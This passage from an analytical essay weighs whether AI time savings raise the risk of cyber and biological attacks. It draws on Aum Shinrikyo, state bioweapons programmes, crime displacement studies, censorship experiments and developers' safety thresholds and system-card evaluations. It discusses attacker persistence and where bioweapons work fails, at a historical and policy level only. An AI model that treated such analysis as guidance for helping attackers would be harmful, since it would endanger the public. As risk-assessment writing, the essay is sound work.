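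When models become cheaper, a rise in attacks is harder to attribute to time savings, because attackers save money too. A lower price can make less valuable targets worthwhile, as in phishing, even if each attack takes as long as before. If open models drove the rise, that is evidence that AI adds to risk, but it does not show how much a particular developer's new closed model would add for people who already have an open one.

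A persistent attack does not mean that the person behind it has become more persistent. An agent that keeps trying for 90 minutes looks persistent to its victim even if its user would have given up after ten. The agent may have made patience unnecessary, or it may have let a patient professional attack more targets. Incident counts cannot distinguish between these cases, so they cannot show which kind of attacker gains from the saved time.

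Investigators could learn more by tracking how many separate groups are active and how many targets each one attacks. They could also measure the time between an attacker's first access and the theft of data to see whether attacks have become faster. Regulators could compare hacking with breaches that AI hardly affects, such as lost laptops. If reports of lost laptops rose as much as reports of hacking in October, companies had probably become more diligent about reporting.

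For now, the rise is decent evidence that AI can increase harm without giving attackers new techniques. It is unknown how much of that increase comes from time saved.

### Why biology may be different

There is no comparable record of attempted biological attacks, and no monthly count that could show a rise. Developers publish some cases of biological misuse. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) describes a threat report that included such cases alongside hacking, fraud and surveillance. But a banned user who asked about biology may have been far from attempting an attack.

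Even perfect records might not show whether AI has increased attacks, because so few take place. Suppose there is one biological attack every five years on average, and AI doubles the rate. The expected number over ten years would rise from two to four. But even without AI, there would be about a 14% chance of seeing four or more. A clear rise would take decades to detect, and the attacks in the meantime could be catastrophic.

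The hacking pattern also depends on agents that can try thousands of computers and start again within minutes, which slow laboratory work does not allow. Faster research could still keep some people from giving up, but a surge in cyberattacks does not show how many.

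## Does effort make would-be attackers give up?

Faster research adds to the risk of an attack mainly if slow research is stopping people now. According to the attrition argument, many people who could complete a harmful task never do, because the work is long, dull and full of failure. In *Book review*, a blog post about the history of biological weapons, the writer recalls struggling at a laboratory bench with only old papers for guidance. The writer thinks a lone attacker who had just ruined a fourth batch in the same way would quite predictably give up.

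Nobody has followed would-be mass killers to see when and why they quit. The evidence comes from other cases, including failed weapons programmes, burglars, students subject to China's internet censorship, and professional hackers.

### Three conditions

The argument holds only if would-be attackers' time budgets fall between the time a task takes with an AI model and the time it takes without one.

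For effort to prevent an attack, people who quit must also not resume the project later or switch to something equally harmful. Someone who drops a project in March and resumes it in October has only lost seven months. If a person abandons a biological attack and builds a bomb instead, the effort required has changed the weapon and perhaps the number of deaths, but it has not prevented an attack.

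Effort can make some people give up for good, while others try again later or do something less harmful. Suppose the effort an attack requires deters 100 people a year who would otherwise have carried one out. If 40 of them later attack anyway, and another 30 do something half as harmful, the effort prevents harm equal to 100 − 40 − 15 = 45 attacks. An AI model that removed all the effort would then add the equivalent of 45 attacks rather than 100.

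People also stop for reasons that have little to do with effort. They may fear arrest, lack a skill or change their minds, and saving them time would not make them resume.

### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo ran the most extensive biological weapons programme known outside any government. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011), a study led by former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig, drew on interviews and correspondence with the cult's former leaders. *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, by Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the research, summarises the findings.

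By 1995 the Aum Shinrikyo cult had about 10,000 members in Japan and was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological programme had studied veterinary medicine and begun doctoral work in virology. After the cult lost badly in the 1990 parliamentary election, its leader, Shoko Asahara, ordered members to acquire botulinum toxin. They released large amounts of what they made, but nobody appears to have fallen ill.

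That autumn, police arrested three of the cult's leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. Expecting a raid to follow, the cult dismantled its weapons facilities. It resumed work in 1992 with anthrax and returned to botulinum toxin in 1993, but failed both times. It had also been working on chemical weapons, which eventually replaced the biological ones. In 1995 members attacked the Tokyo subway with sarin, a nerve agent.

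Aum therefore meets none of the three conditions. Its members kept trying for years, resumed work after stopping, and switched to a different weapon that did kill people. Bleek concludes that repeated failure did not dissuade them.

The cult's failures came mostly from a lack of hands-on skill. In CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), Danzig says this kind of work takes a "hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab", which the head of the programme did not have. Secrecy made matters worse. The cult avoided legitimate suppliers because it feared that investigators could trace the purchases, and it lost more than a year of work because it feared a raid.

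Impatience also played some part. Bleek describes the cult's members as having short attention spans and little regard for technical difficulties, so the cult seems to have kept pursuing its goal but lost patience with any one method. Saving such a group time might have kept it working on one method for longer. That probably would not have been enough for it to succeed, because Bleek thinks it would have faced several more obstacles even if it had overcome the one that stopped it.

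Cult members also face pressure to continue that someone working alone does not, so they may keep going when they would otherwise have quit. About a dozen members of the inner circle carried out the crimes themselves, starting with lesser ones, and each crime made it harder for them to leave.

### Government weapons programmes

Most governments that tried to develop biological weapons struggled as well, despite having more money and scientists. In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ouagrham-Gormley (2015) argues that developing these weapons is difficult, slow and expensive, and rarely produces the expected results whatever the investment. Her cases are the Soviet, American, Iraqi and South African programmes, along with Aum. Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016) discuss the book at length in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, which includes her reply.

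| Programme | Did impatience hold it back? | Main causes of failure or delay |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | No, it ran for decades | Organisation: political interference and scattered teams. Secrecy, which also encouraged bad science |
| United States | Partly, as low priority led to stop-and-go projects | Organisation: poor coordination and repeated restructuring |
| Iraq | No clear sign | Hands-on skill: party loyalists replaced scientists. Violent political interference and secrecy |
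| South Africa | No clear sign | Organisation: the director used the programme for personal gain. Secrecy, and staff chosen for loyalty |
| Aum Shinrikyo | Partly | Hands-on skill and secrecy, with poor management |

Only the Soviet and American programmes produced working weapons by Ouagrham-Gormley's definition, which requires that a weapon be able to cause mass casualties. The Soviet programme started about 20 years before the American one, yet by the 1960s the two had achieved similar results. The Soviet programme's extra years evidently did not make up for its bad organisation. Faster reading would not have helped the South African programme much either while its director was diverting the money.

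Hands-on skill takes time to acquire because it requires practice. But people also learn it from one another, and written instructions leave much of it out. The Soviet and American programmes had long delays and repeated failures when they moved work between sites or teams. George Mason University (2024) summarises Ouagrham-Gormley's view that AI does not remove this barrier, because new tools require new expertise. The 2025 laboratory trial, in which AI models did not raise the completion rate, fits her view, at least for the models of that year.

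Her account does give delay some importance. She argues that inspections can disrupt a programme even if they don't uncover everything, and that disruption early on, while people are still building up knowledge, can derail it. If she is right, saving time at that stage could presumably help a government programme survive.

The barriers may also be lower than the word "failure" suggests. In Eden and colleagues' roundtable, the political scientist Jacques Hymans complains that the book never clearly defines success. He points to an accidental anthrax leak from a Soviet facility in 1979, which might have killed tens of thousands of people if the wind had been blowing towards the town. Ouagrham-Gormley replies that this was an accident with material still under development, and that an agent alone is not a weapon. Both points seem right, but anyone estimating the risk of a disaster has to consider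 that a program could kill many people without producing a finished weapon.

These histories are weak evidence of how many people give up because of the effort, but much better evidence of what stops those who persist. Historians only know about programmes that lasted long enough to leave a trace, so someone who bought two textbooks and lost interest within a month would not appear in the histories.

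Beliefs about effort may also affect who starts a weapons project. Eden and colleagues quote an al-Qaeda leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, who said that the group became interested in biological weapons because its enemies repeatedly expressed concern about how simple they were to make. Asahara later suspected that Americans had exaggerated the ease of making them to waste the time of groups like his. An AI model could likewise draw people into a project by making it look easy, whether or not it was.

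Another contributor to the roundtable, Alexander Montgomery, asks whether it might be better to let such people waste their efforts on weapons that will not work. Ouagrham-Gormley disagrees, because what is achievable can depend on the setting, and intelligence agencies have a poor record of judging it. Still, if a tedious project keeps a committed group busy for years, an AI model that quickly convinced the group to abandon it might free its members to do something simpler.

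Philip Egert similarly argues that terrorist groups weigh a weapon that might work at some distant date against conventional explosives that they can use whenever they choose. If the weapon takes more effort, they will probably switch to a different attack. That attack would usually kill far fewer people than a successful epidemic, so the added effort could still prevent a great deal of harm.

### Burglars who find a locked door

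Criminologists have much more data on what happens when ordinary crime becomes harder. Situational crime prevention tries to make an offence harder, riskier or less rewarding, without trying to change the offender's character. A town might add locks, gates or better lighting. The worry is that burglars will move to the next street, which criminologists call displacement.

In *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, Guerette and Bowers (2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of such measures, which contained 574 separate checks for side effects. Crime appeared to move elsewhere in 26% of the checks, and places or times outside the scheme appeared to benefit in 27%. When crime moved, the increase was on average smaller than the reduction the measure had achieved.

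These percentages are rough. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, two reviewers recorded whether each result was "consistent with" displacement or a wider benefit, which is a weaker standard than proof of either.

Newer reviews give broadly similar answers. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* (2014) covers 43 studies of larger areas, such as whole towns, and finds that displacement was uncommon. CREST's *The Unintended Consequences of Crime Prevention Measures* covers studies published up to March 2021. It reports displacement in 38 of the 69 studies that looked for it (55%) and wider benefits in 30 of the 33 that looked for them (91%).

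Guerette and Bowers's 26% is a share of individual checks for displacement, with between five and six checks per evaluation on average, while CREST's 55% is a share of studies. The rise from 26% to 55% therefore does not mean that displacement has become more common. If a study made five independent checks, each with a 26% chance of finding displacement, it would have a 78% chance of finding some.

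Offenders do not always move on to another target, because finding one takes effort and an unfamiliar street is harder to judge than a familiar one. When the criminologists Bennett and Wright interviewed burglars in the 1980s, only 43% said they would look for another opportunity if something prevented a burglary. Some took the setback as bad luck and gave up for the day. EUCPN's *Does crime prevented mean crime displaced?* (2022), a European overview, also predicts that many offenders will give up when they cannot find an easy target.

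This is the best evidence that modest obstacles can stop people who intended to do harm. However, most evaluations cover only a short period, so they may not show whether people gave up for good or only for the day. They also tend to cover only nearby areas, so they would usually miss a burglar who started working in another city.

The research is weakest on whether people switch to a different kind of crime. CREST found 28 studies in which crime moved to another place, but only three in which offenders changed their tactics, two in which they changed the type of crime and one in which they chose a different type of target. Few researchers had looked for these changes, so the low counts don't show that such changes are rare. CREST says the gap matters most for crimes such as terrorism, where the choice of target and tactics is so important.

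These results are also hard to apply to AI because the evaluations rarely separate effort from risk. A stronger door makes a burglary both slower and noisier, while a police patrol adds risk without adding work. An AI model that saves an attacker's time may leave the risk of arrest mostly unchanged, so it would not undo everything that a locked door achieves.

Burglars have also usually invested little in any one house, so their response to a setback may not show how someone who has planned a massacre for a year would react.

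### Free tools around Chinese censorship

China's government relies heavily on friction to keep people away from foreign news. In a statement for the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, the political scientist Margaret Roberts describes friction as a tax on information. People can get around the blocks on foreign websites, but doing so takes time and money, so most do not bother.

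Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tested what happens when someone removes that tax. They randomly gave some university students in Beijing free access to a tool for bypassing the censorship, and recorded which foreign websites those students visited over 18 months. (A draft from 2018 gives the total number of students as 1,800, while a later summary gives about 1,400.)

Friction does not seem to have been the main obstacle to reading foreign news, since hardly any students started reading it once they had the tool for bypassing censorship. In the 2018 draft, Chen and Yang report that nearly half of the students never used the tool. SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a Stanford summary of the published version, reports that fewer than 5% of those who received no encouragement used it to read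 foreign news.

Other students received the tool and four months of encouragement. Newsletters introduced them to foreign websites, and news quizzes paid small cash rewards. The time they spent reading the *New York Times* Chinese edition rose from almost nothing to 5.6 minutes a week, and they kept reading foreign news after the rewards stopped. They also became more critical of the government and more likely to plan to study abroad.

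Chen and Yang infer that students had underestimated the value of uncensored news. Fear of punishment probably doesn't explain the low demand, since a few newsletters and quizzes would hardly have removed that fear.

The experiment counts against a simple version of the attrition argument, in which many people want to do something and only the effort stops them. Many people who don't attempt a harmful task presumably don't want to, and making it easier won't change that. But the experiment removed only a small obstacle. Students in Beijing could already choose from more than a dozen tools, some free, so anyone who badly wanted foreign news probably had access to it before the study began.

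Chen and Yang's draft also offers some evidence that small costs matter once people do want something. When the free period ended, about 23% of the students whom the encouragement had introduced to foreign news paid to keep their access, which cost at most $25 a month. The other 77% may have lost interest or found another way in, but the price probably deterred some of them.

Friction can also suddenly stop deterring people. APARC's *China's Great Firewall Is Built on Friction-based Censorship, Says Margaret Roberts* reports that downloads of tools for evading the firewall rose after the government blocked Instagram in September 2014, during protests in Hong Kong. Many of the new users wanted their entertainment back, but once they had the tools, they also began to explore banned political material. Roberts calls this the weak point of friction, because people become willing to make the effort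 in a crisis.

Something similar could happen with attackers. A person who has learned to use an AI agent for ordinary work has already done the tedious setup. If that person later develops a grievance, they have less work left to do before acting on it.

### Hackers under delay

Some defenders try to use attackers' psychology against them, for example by leading them to waste time. IARPA, a US agency that funds research for the intelligence services, set up the ReSCIND programme to study how defenders might exploit attackers' mental biases. Its experiments could in principle show directly whether frustration makes hackers quit.

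*Risk Psychology & Cyber-Attack Tactics* (Kim, Carney and colleagues, 2025) analysed two of these experiments. Security professionals spent two eight-hour days attacking a simulated company network. Of the 33 people in the analysis, 17 were in a control group and 16 received a treatment called "triggers". A language model sorted the alerts each person set off into 11 categories, such as searching for weaknesses or moving between computers.

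The treatment had no statistically significant effect on how often people used these techniques (p = 0.19). Kim and colleagues advise caution because the experiments had so few participants that they could easily have missed a moderate effect.

Counting techniques is also a poor way to detect wasted time. About 71% of the recorded activity was reconnaissance, or looking around the network. A hacker who spends an afternoon searching in the wrong place could set off as many alerts as one making good progress. The analysis does not report frustration, progress towards the objectives or how long people kept trying. It leaves out 31 participants, mainly because their data were incomplete, and anyone who lost patience and stopped early might have been among them.

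Participants who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking did less reconnaissance but moved between computers more often. If hackers approach the same network so differently, a delay that discourages one may barely affect another. However, the counts of these actions varied more than the statistical model assumed, which tends to make such patterns look more certain than they are.

Kim and colleagues credit the Tularosa study, an earlier experiment, with initial insights into attackers' biases, and it helped to inspire ReSCIND. But any experiment that hires professionals for fixed working days will struggle to measure quitting, for the same reason that trials with paid volunteers do. A bug bounty programme, in which a company pays outsiders who find flaws in its software, might be a better setting because participants are free to leave. The company could make some of its systems slow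 and confusing, leave others unchanged, and compare how soon people gave up on each.

### Persistent attackers and a larger pool

The most serious objection to the attrition argument is that anyone who gets as far as a real attempt at mass harm has already persisted despite the law, the danger and repeated failure, so a few more months of dull work will hardly put them off. Aum's members tried for about five years, and the Soviet programme continued for decades. For attackers like these, saving time matters little unless it helps them finish before someone stops them.

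However, effort may be the reason known attackers are so persistent. If a task takes years, only people willing to work for years can get anywhere with it, so they are the ones in the histories. If the same task took a week, people with much less commitment might attempt it too. Past attackers may therefore be a poor guide to who would attempt an easy task.

If AI keeps some would-be attackers from giving up, the added risk depends on how many there are and how capable they are. Suppose four persistent groups a year each have a 5% chance of success, for an expected 0.2 successful attacks a year. Another 200 people consider an attack and drop the idea within weeks. If an AI model keeps 20 of them going and each has a 1% chance of success, the expected total doubles to 0.4. If each has only a 0.1% chance, the total rises to 0.22.

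The weapons programmes suggest that the lower figure is more accurate for biology, since the people who kept going still lacked hands-on skill or a working organisation. In hacking, the newcomers may be far more capable. RAND's researchers found that an AI agent could solve every challenge in their trial even when its instructions contained no meaningful hacking knowledge, so a beginner who keeps trying for an hour could have much of an expert's ability.

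The number of newcomers is harder to guess. The evidence on burglars suggests that modest obstacles deter weakly committed people, although fear of arrest explains part of this. The evidence on Chinese students suggests that removing an obstacle attracts few people who did not already want what it blocked. If only two of the 200 kept going, instead of 20, they would raise the total by at most a tenth, even with a 1% chance of success.

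Commitment can also be brief. Someone who is furious for a week will not finish a six-month project but could finish one that takes two days. Shorter tasks could therefore lead to attacks by people who would not appear in studies of long-running weapons programmes.

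## Whether developers and governments count saved time

Before releasing a model, a developer has to decide whether it needs stronger safeguards, usually without knowing how many would-be attackers give up because of the effort. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each published a policy for making this decision, with thresholds that describe abilities that would make a model dangerous enough to need extra protection. None of the misuse thresholds mentions hours or days, but most are worded loosely enough that saved time could count.

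### What the thresholds require

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical, and a model that reaches High needs safeguards before release. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has separate thresholds for known and new chemical and biological weapons. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, uses similar wording for weapons and cyberattacks.

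| Threshold | Decisive words | Could saved time alone be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, known biological and chemical threats (High) | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices | Possibly |
| OpenAI, cyberattacks (High) | "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" | Probably, if the model automates the work |
| Anthropic, known weapons | "significantly help" people with basic technical training | Possibly |
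| Anthropic, new weapons | "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" | No |
| Google, weapons and cyberattacks | "additional expected harm at severe scale" | Yes, if enough extra attacks succeed |

Google's wording is the closest to a calculation of expected harm. A model that only saved time would cross the threshold if it let enough additional attempts succeed. However, whether a model crosses it depends on "reference scenarios" that the framework does not describe. If Google assumed very patient attackers in those scenarios, it would find little added harm.

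OpenAI's biological threshold concerns "novice uplift", the company's term as reported by Fortune (2025). The baseline is a novice with unlimited access to the tools of 2021, which does not imply unlimited time. Saved time could count for a lot if OpenAI assumed that this novice had ordinary patience, but would count for nothing if it assumed they would keep searching until they succeeded.

OpenAI's cyber threshold is about scale, so it comes closer to counting labour. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the threshold requires "automating", because AI might massively boost human hackers before it automates their work. The wording may matter less for OpenAI's newest models. OpenAI rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High, and has since said that it cannot rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a newer one.

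All three companies compare a model with a fixed point in the past. Google's baseline is a world without generative AI, and Anthropic's policy for new weapons suggests using the best models of 2023. A fixed baseline matters because time savings can build up gradually. If each of ten successive models cut the time for an attack by 10%, none would look alarming next to its predecessor, but together they would cut it by about 65%. Google can still take recent models into account later, when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, because it may consider whether other public models are equally capable and have weaker safeguards.

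### How Anthropic narrowed its threshold

Until May 2026, Anthropic's threshold for new weapons also used the words "significantly help". In its April system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic conceded that, on a "very literal reading", this model and many others already met that standard by making people generally more productive. But the danger Anthropic had in mind was a major change in what attackers could do, like having constant access to a world-leading expert. It said it would probably revise the policy.

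Anthropic revised the threshold the following month and said the new wording would "better track the threat model of concern" (Anthropic, 2026). A model now crosses the threshold only if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of a few leading specialists. Faster work by a team that already has such a specialist no longer counts.

In June, Anthropic judged that the next leading model, Claude Mythos 5, did not cross the new threshold, although it could probably speed up expert teams developing new biological weapons and "materially increase their chances of success". That increase could be enough under Google's standard of expected harm, and it arguably would have been enough under Anthropic's old wording.

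Anthropic nevertheless gave the public version of the model, Claude Fable 5, filters that restrict advanced biological research. Users who trigger them get an older model instead. Anthropic said it remained concerned about the risk and that the model might already be able to replace top experts in a few areas. Speed may have contributed to this decision, but its influence cannot be separated from that of the model's expertise.

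The policy is also inconsistent about saved time. Once a model crosses either weapons threshold, Anthropic recommends that its developer make a strong argument that attackers will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm. Saved time affects that likelihood, so a developer following the recommendation would have to consider faster work by experts after a model crosses the threshold for new weapons, but not when deciding whether the model has crossed it.

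Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, the area with the clearest evidence that AI saves attackers labour. The company still addresses the problem, since Fable 5 also has filters for cybersecurity.

### Times reported in system cards

System cards rarely include a proper comparison of completion times. The closest example in Anthropic's 2026 cards is an exercise with Mythos 5. Six biologists with doctorates, three of them specialists in plant disease and three general microbiologists, were each paired with an expert in using language models. Each pair had 16 hours to design a strategy against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Expert graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, or 72.5 on average.

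At eight hours a day, 72.5 days is 580 hours, so the pairs worked about 36 times as fast, or 18 times if the graders were estimating one person's labour. Nobody timed a pair without AI, and people can misjudge such savings badly, as METR's programmers did. An unaided pair might also have written a shorter plan that was just as good. But even using the lowest estimate and counting both people's hours, the graders would have to have overestimated by a factor of ten for AI to have saved no time. The more serious limitation is that the exercise produced only written plans.

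Anthropic called this exercise the strongest single sign that the model might meet the threshold for new weapons. The reason seems to have been the scores rather than the time, because two of the three general pairs outscored all three specialist pairs. With so few pairs, this could easily have happened by chance.

Saved time counted more directly in the tests of Mythos Preview. More than a dozen experts rated how much the model would help an attacker, on a scale from 0 to 4. A rating of 2 meant that the model gives specific, usable information, fills gaps in neighbouring fields and "saves expert meaningful time". Anthropic treated a median of 2 or more as a meaningful sign that a model could help with known weapons, and Mythos Preview's median was 2.

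On the same scale, a model that cut a two-year project to two weeks could still get only a 2 if its advice was otherwise ordinary. A 3 required advice comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, and a 4 required rare insights that few experts could provide. Only ratings of 4 counted as a sign of danger from new weapons.

Anthropic applied the protections for known weapons to both models, partly because of evidence that the models could save experts substantial time. But the threshold for known weapons is about people with basic technical training, not experts. Anthropic seems to have used experts' saved time mainly as evidence of how much weapons knowledge the models contain, reasonably assuming that a model that can speed up an expert can also help a beginner learn.

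Another test of Mythos Preview gave biologists a fixed 16 hours to write a detailed laboratory protocol, a design that can hide time savings. Graders checked each protocol for 18 possible critical failures. Biologists using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 failures, compared with 6.6 for those using an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic did not compare how soon the groups reached a given standard.

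A developer may add safeguards even without a clear result. In 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stronger protections because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop weapons. A precautionary rule like this can protect against unmeasured time savings, as long as the model also provides enough knowledge to raise concern.

### Official guidance

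Governments have been less specific than the developers. In the second draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1, 2025), the US standards agency NIST encourages developers to consider marginal risk. Saved time can be part of that risk, but the concept includes no threshold for how large a saving should matter.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its description of weapons and cyber risks includes significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors or significantly increasing the harm they can do. Long, tedious work is a barrier in the ordinary sense, so a company could count saved time under the Code. But the description does not name time, cost or effort, so a company could also decide that only a lack of knowledge or skill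 counts as a barrier.

### The case for leaving time out

The best argument for a threshold based only on capability is that almost any good assistant saves time. A model that summarises papers and fixes code will do so for an attacker as well as anyone else. If a threefold saving, the median in METR's survey, were enough to cross a threshold, many ordinary models might cross it, and the threshold would no longer help a developer decide which models need special protection. Anthropic made essentially this objection to its own wording in April.

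Broad restrictions also affect legitimate biologists, who can trigger Fable 5's filters. Anthropic is therefore setting up a programme to give vetted users access to the stronger model. It admits that it favoured wide coverage over precision to release Fable sooner.

A capability test is also easier to audit. An outside expert can check whether a model's protocol would work. To check how much time the model saves, the expert would need a control group and would have to decide whose time to measure, since a beginner and a specialist may save very different amounts.

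Capability thresholds can also be hard to audit in practice. MCNAIR reviewed Anthropic's later decision that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not replace the specialists needed for new weapons. The decision rested mostly on experts' judgments that the model had poor strategic sense and weak ideas, and MCNAIR notes that fewer than ten experts may have been involved. An outsider could at least check completion times more easily than an opinion about strategic sense.

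The argument about useful tools is also weaker than it seems. If every model saves attackers time, the risk may be widespread. Counting saved time also doesn't require restricting every task, because filters can block help with the dangerous parts of biology while still allowing help with general reading and programming.

### The case for counting it

A developer that leaves saved time out of its estimate will tend to underestimate risk. Suppose that a model adds two units of risk by giving people new abilities and another two by saving them time, and that the developer adds safeguards when the added risk exceeds three units. If it counted only new abilities, it would release the model without safeguards. The omission could make the developer overestimate risk only if the model wasted attackers' time overall, as the models' bad advice may have done for some people in the laboratory trial.

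The bias is probably worst for capable attackers, because they are the most likely to succeed eventually without AI. Help for them counts for little under a threshold based on whether AI replaces missing expertise. A developer is also inconsistent if it counts slowing attackers down as a benefit of its safeguards but ignores the time its model saves them.

Other parts of the process can counteract this bias. Developers often test versions of a model without safeguards, and some add protection whenever they cannot rule out a danger. These practices may cancel the bias, but nobody can tell unless the developer estimates how much time the model saves.

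### Possible compromises

A developer could count saved time only at the steps that are known to stop attackers. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons already focuses on the "primary barrier", although it counts only replacing missing experts, not speeding up experts' work. Google DeepMind researchers similarly suggested concentrating on the stages of a cyberattack that require the most resources. Counting only these steps would exclude most general productivity gains, but it is hard to know which steps matter. In the laboratory trial, some cloning failures at first seemed to come from a lack of manual skill but were caused by poor choices of materials.

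A threshold could also require a minimum speed-up for the whole project. Anthropic has a similar threshold for AI research, which can be met if AI doubles the rate of progress. It explicitly does not treat doubling each person's productivity as doubling progress, and the same distinction would be useful for attacks. However, a company would have to estimate an attacker's progress from trials, whereas it can observe its own research speeding up. Even for AI research, Anthropic has revised the threshold repeatedly and calls it difficult to put into practice.

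The minimum speed-up could be lower for more severe harms. Google's framework already has a lower tier for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks that would cause "significant but not severe harm". A developer could require a large speed-up for that tier and a smaller one for attacks that might kill millions.

In the earlier example of novices who spend two months on average, halving the time an attack takes raises their chance of success from 5% to 8%. Suppose a developer would accept a rise of this size, but no larger, for one kind of attack. For an attack ten times as damaging, a rise of only 0.3 percentage points, to 5.3%, would add the same harm. Saving about 7.5% of the time, or two weeks out of six months, would be enough to cause that rise.

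Almost any useful model might save that much time, and no realistic trial could measure so small a saving. A minimum based strictly on severity would then cover nearly every tool for the worst harms, which was the original objection. A developer could instead apply safeguards to the most dangerous steps regardless of the measured saving, and require a minimum speed-up only for less severe attacks.

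Developers could also report times without setting a threshold. In a trial like Anthropic's 16-hour protocol test, researchers could save each participant's draft every hour and have graders score them in random order.
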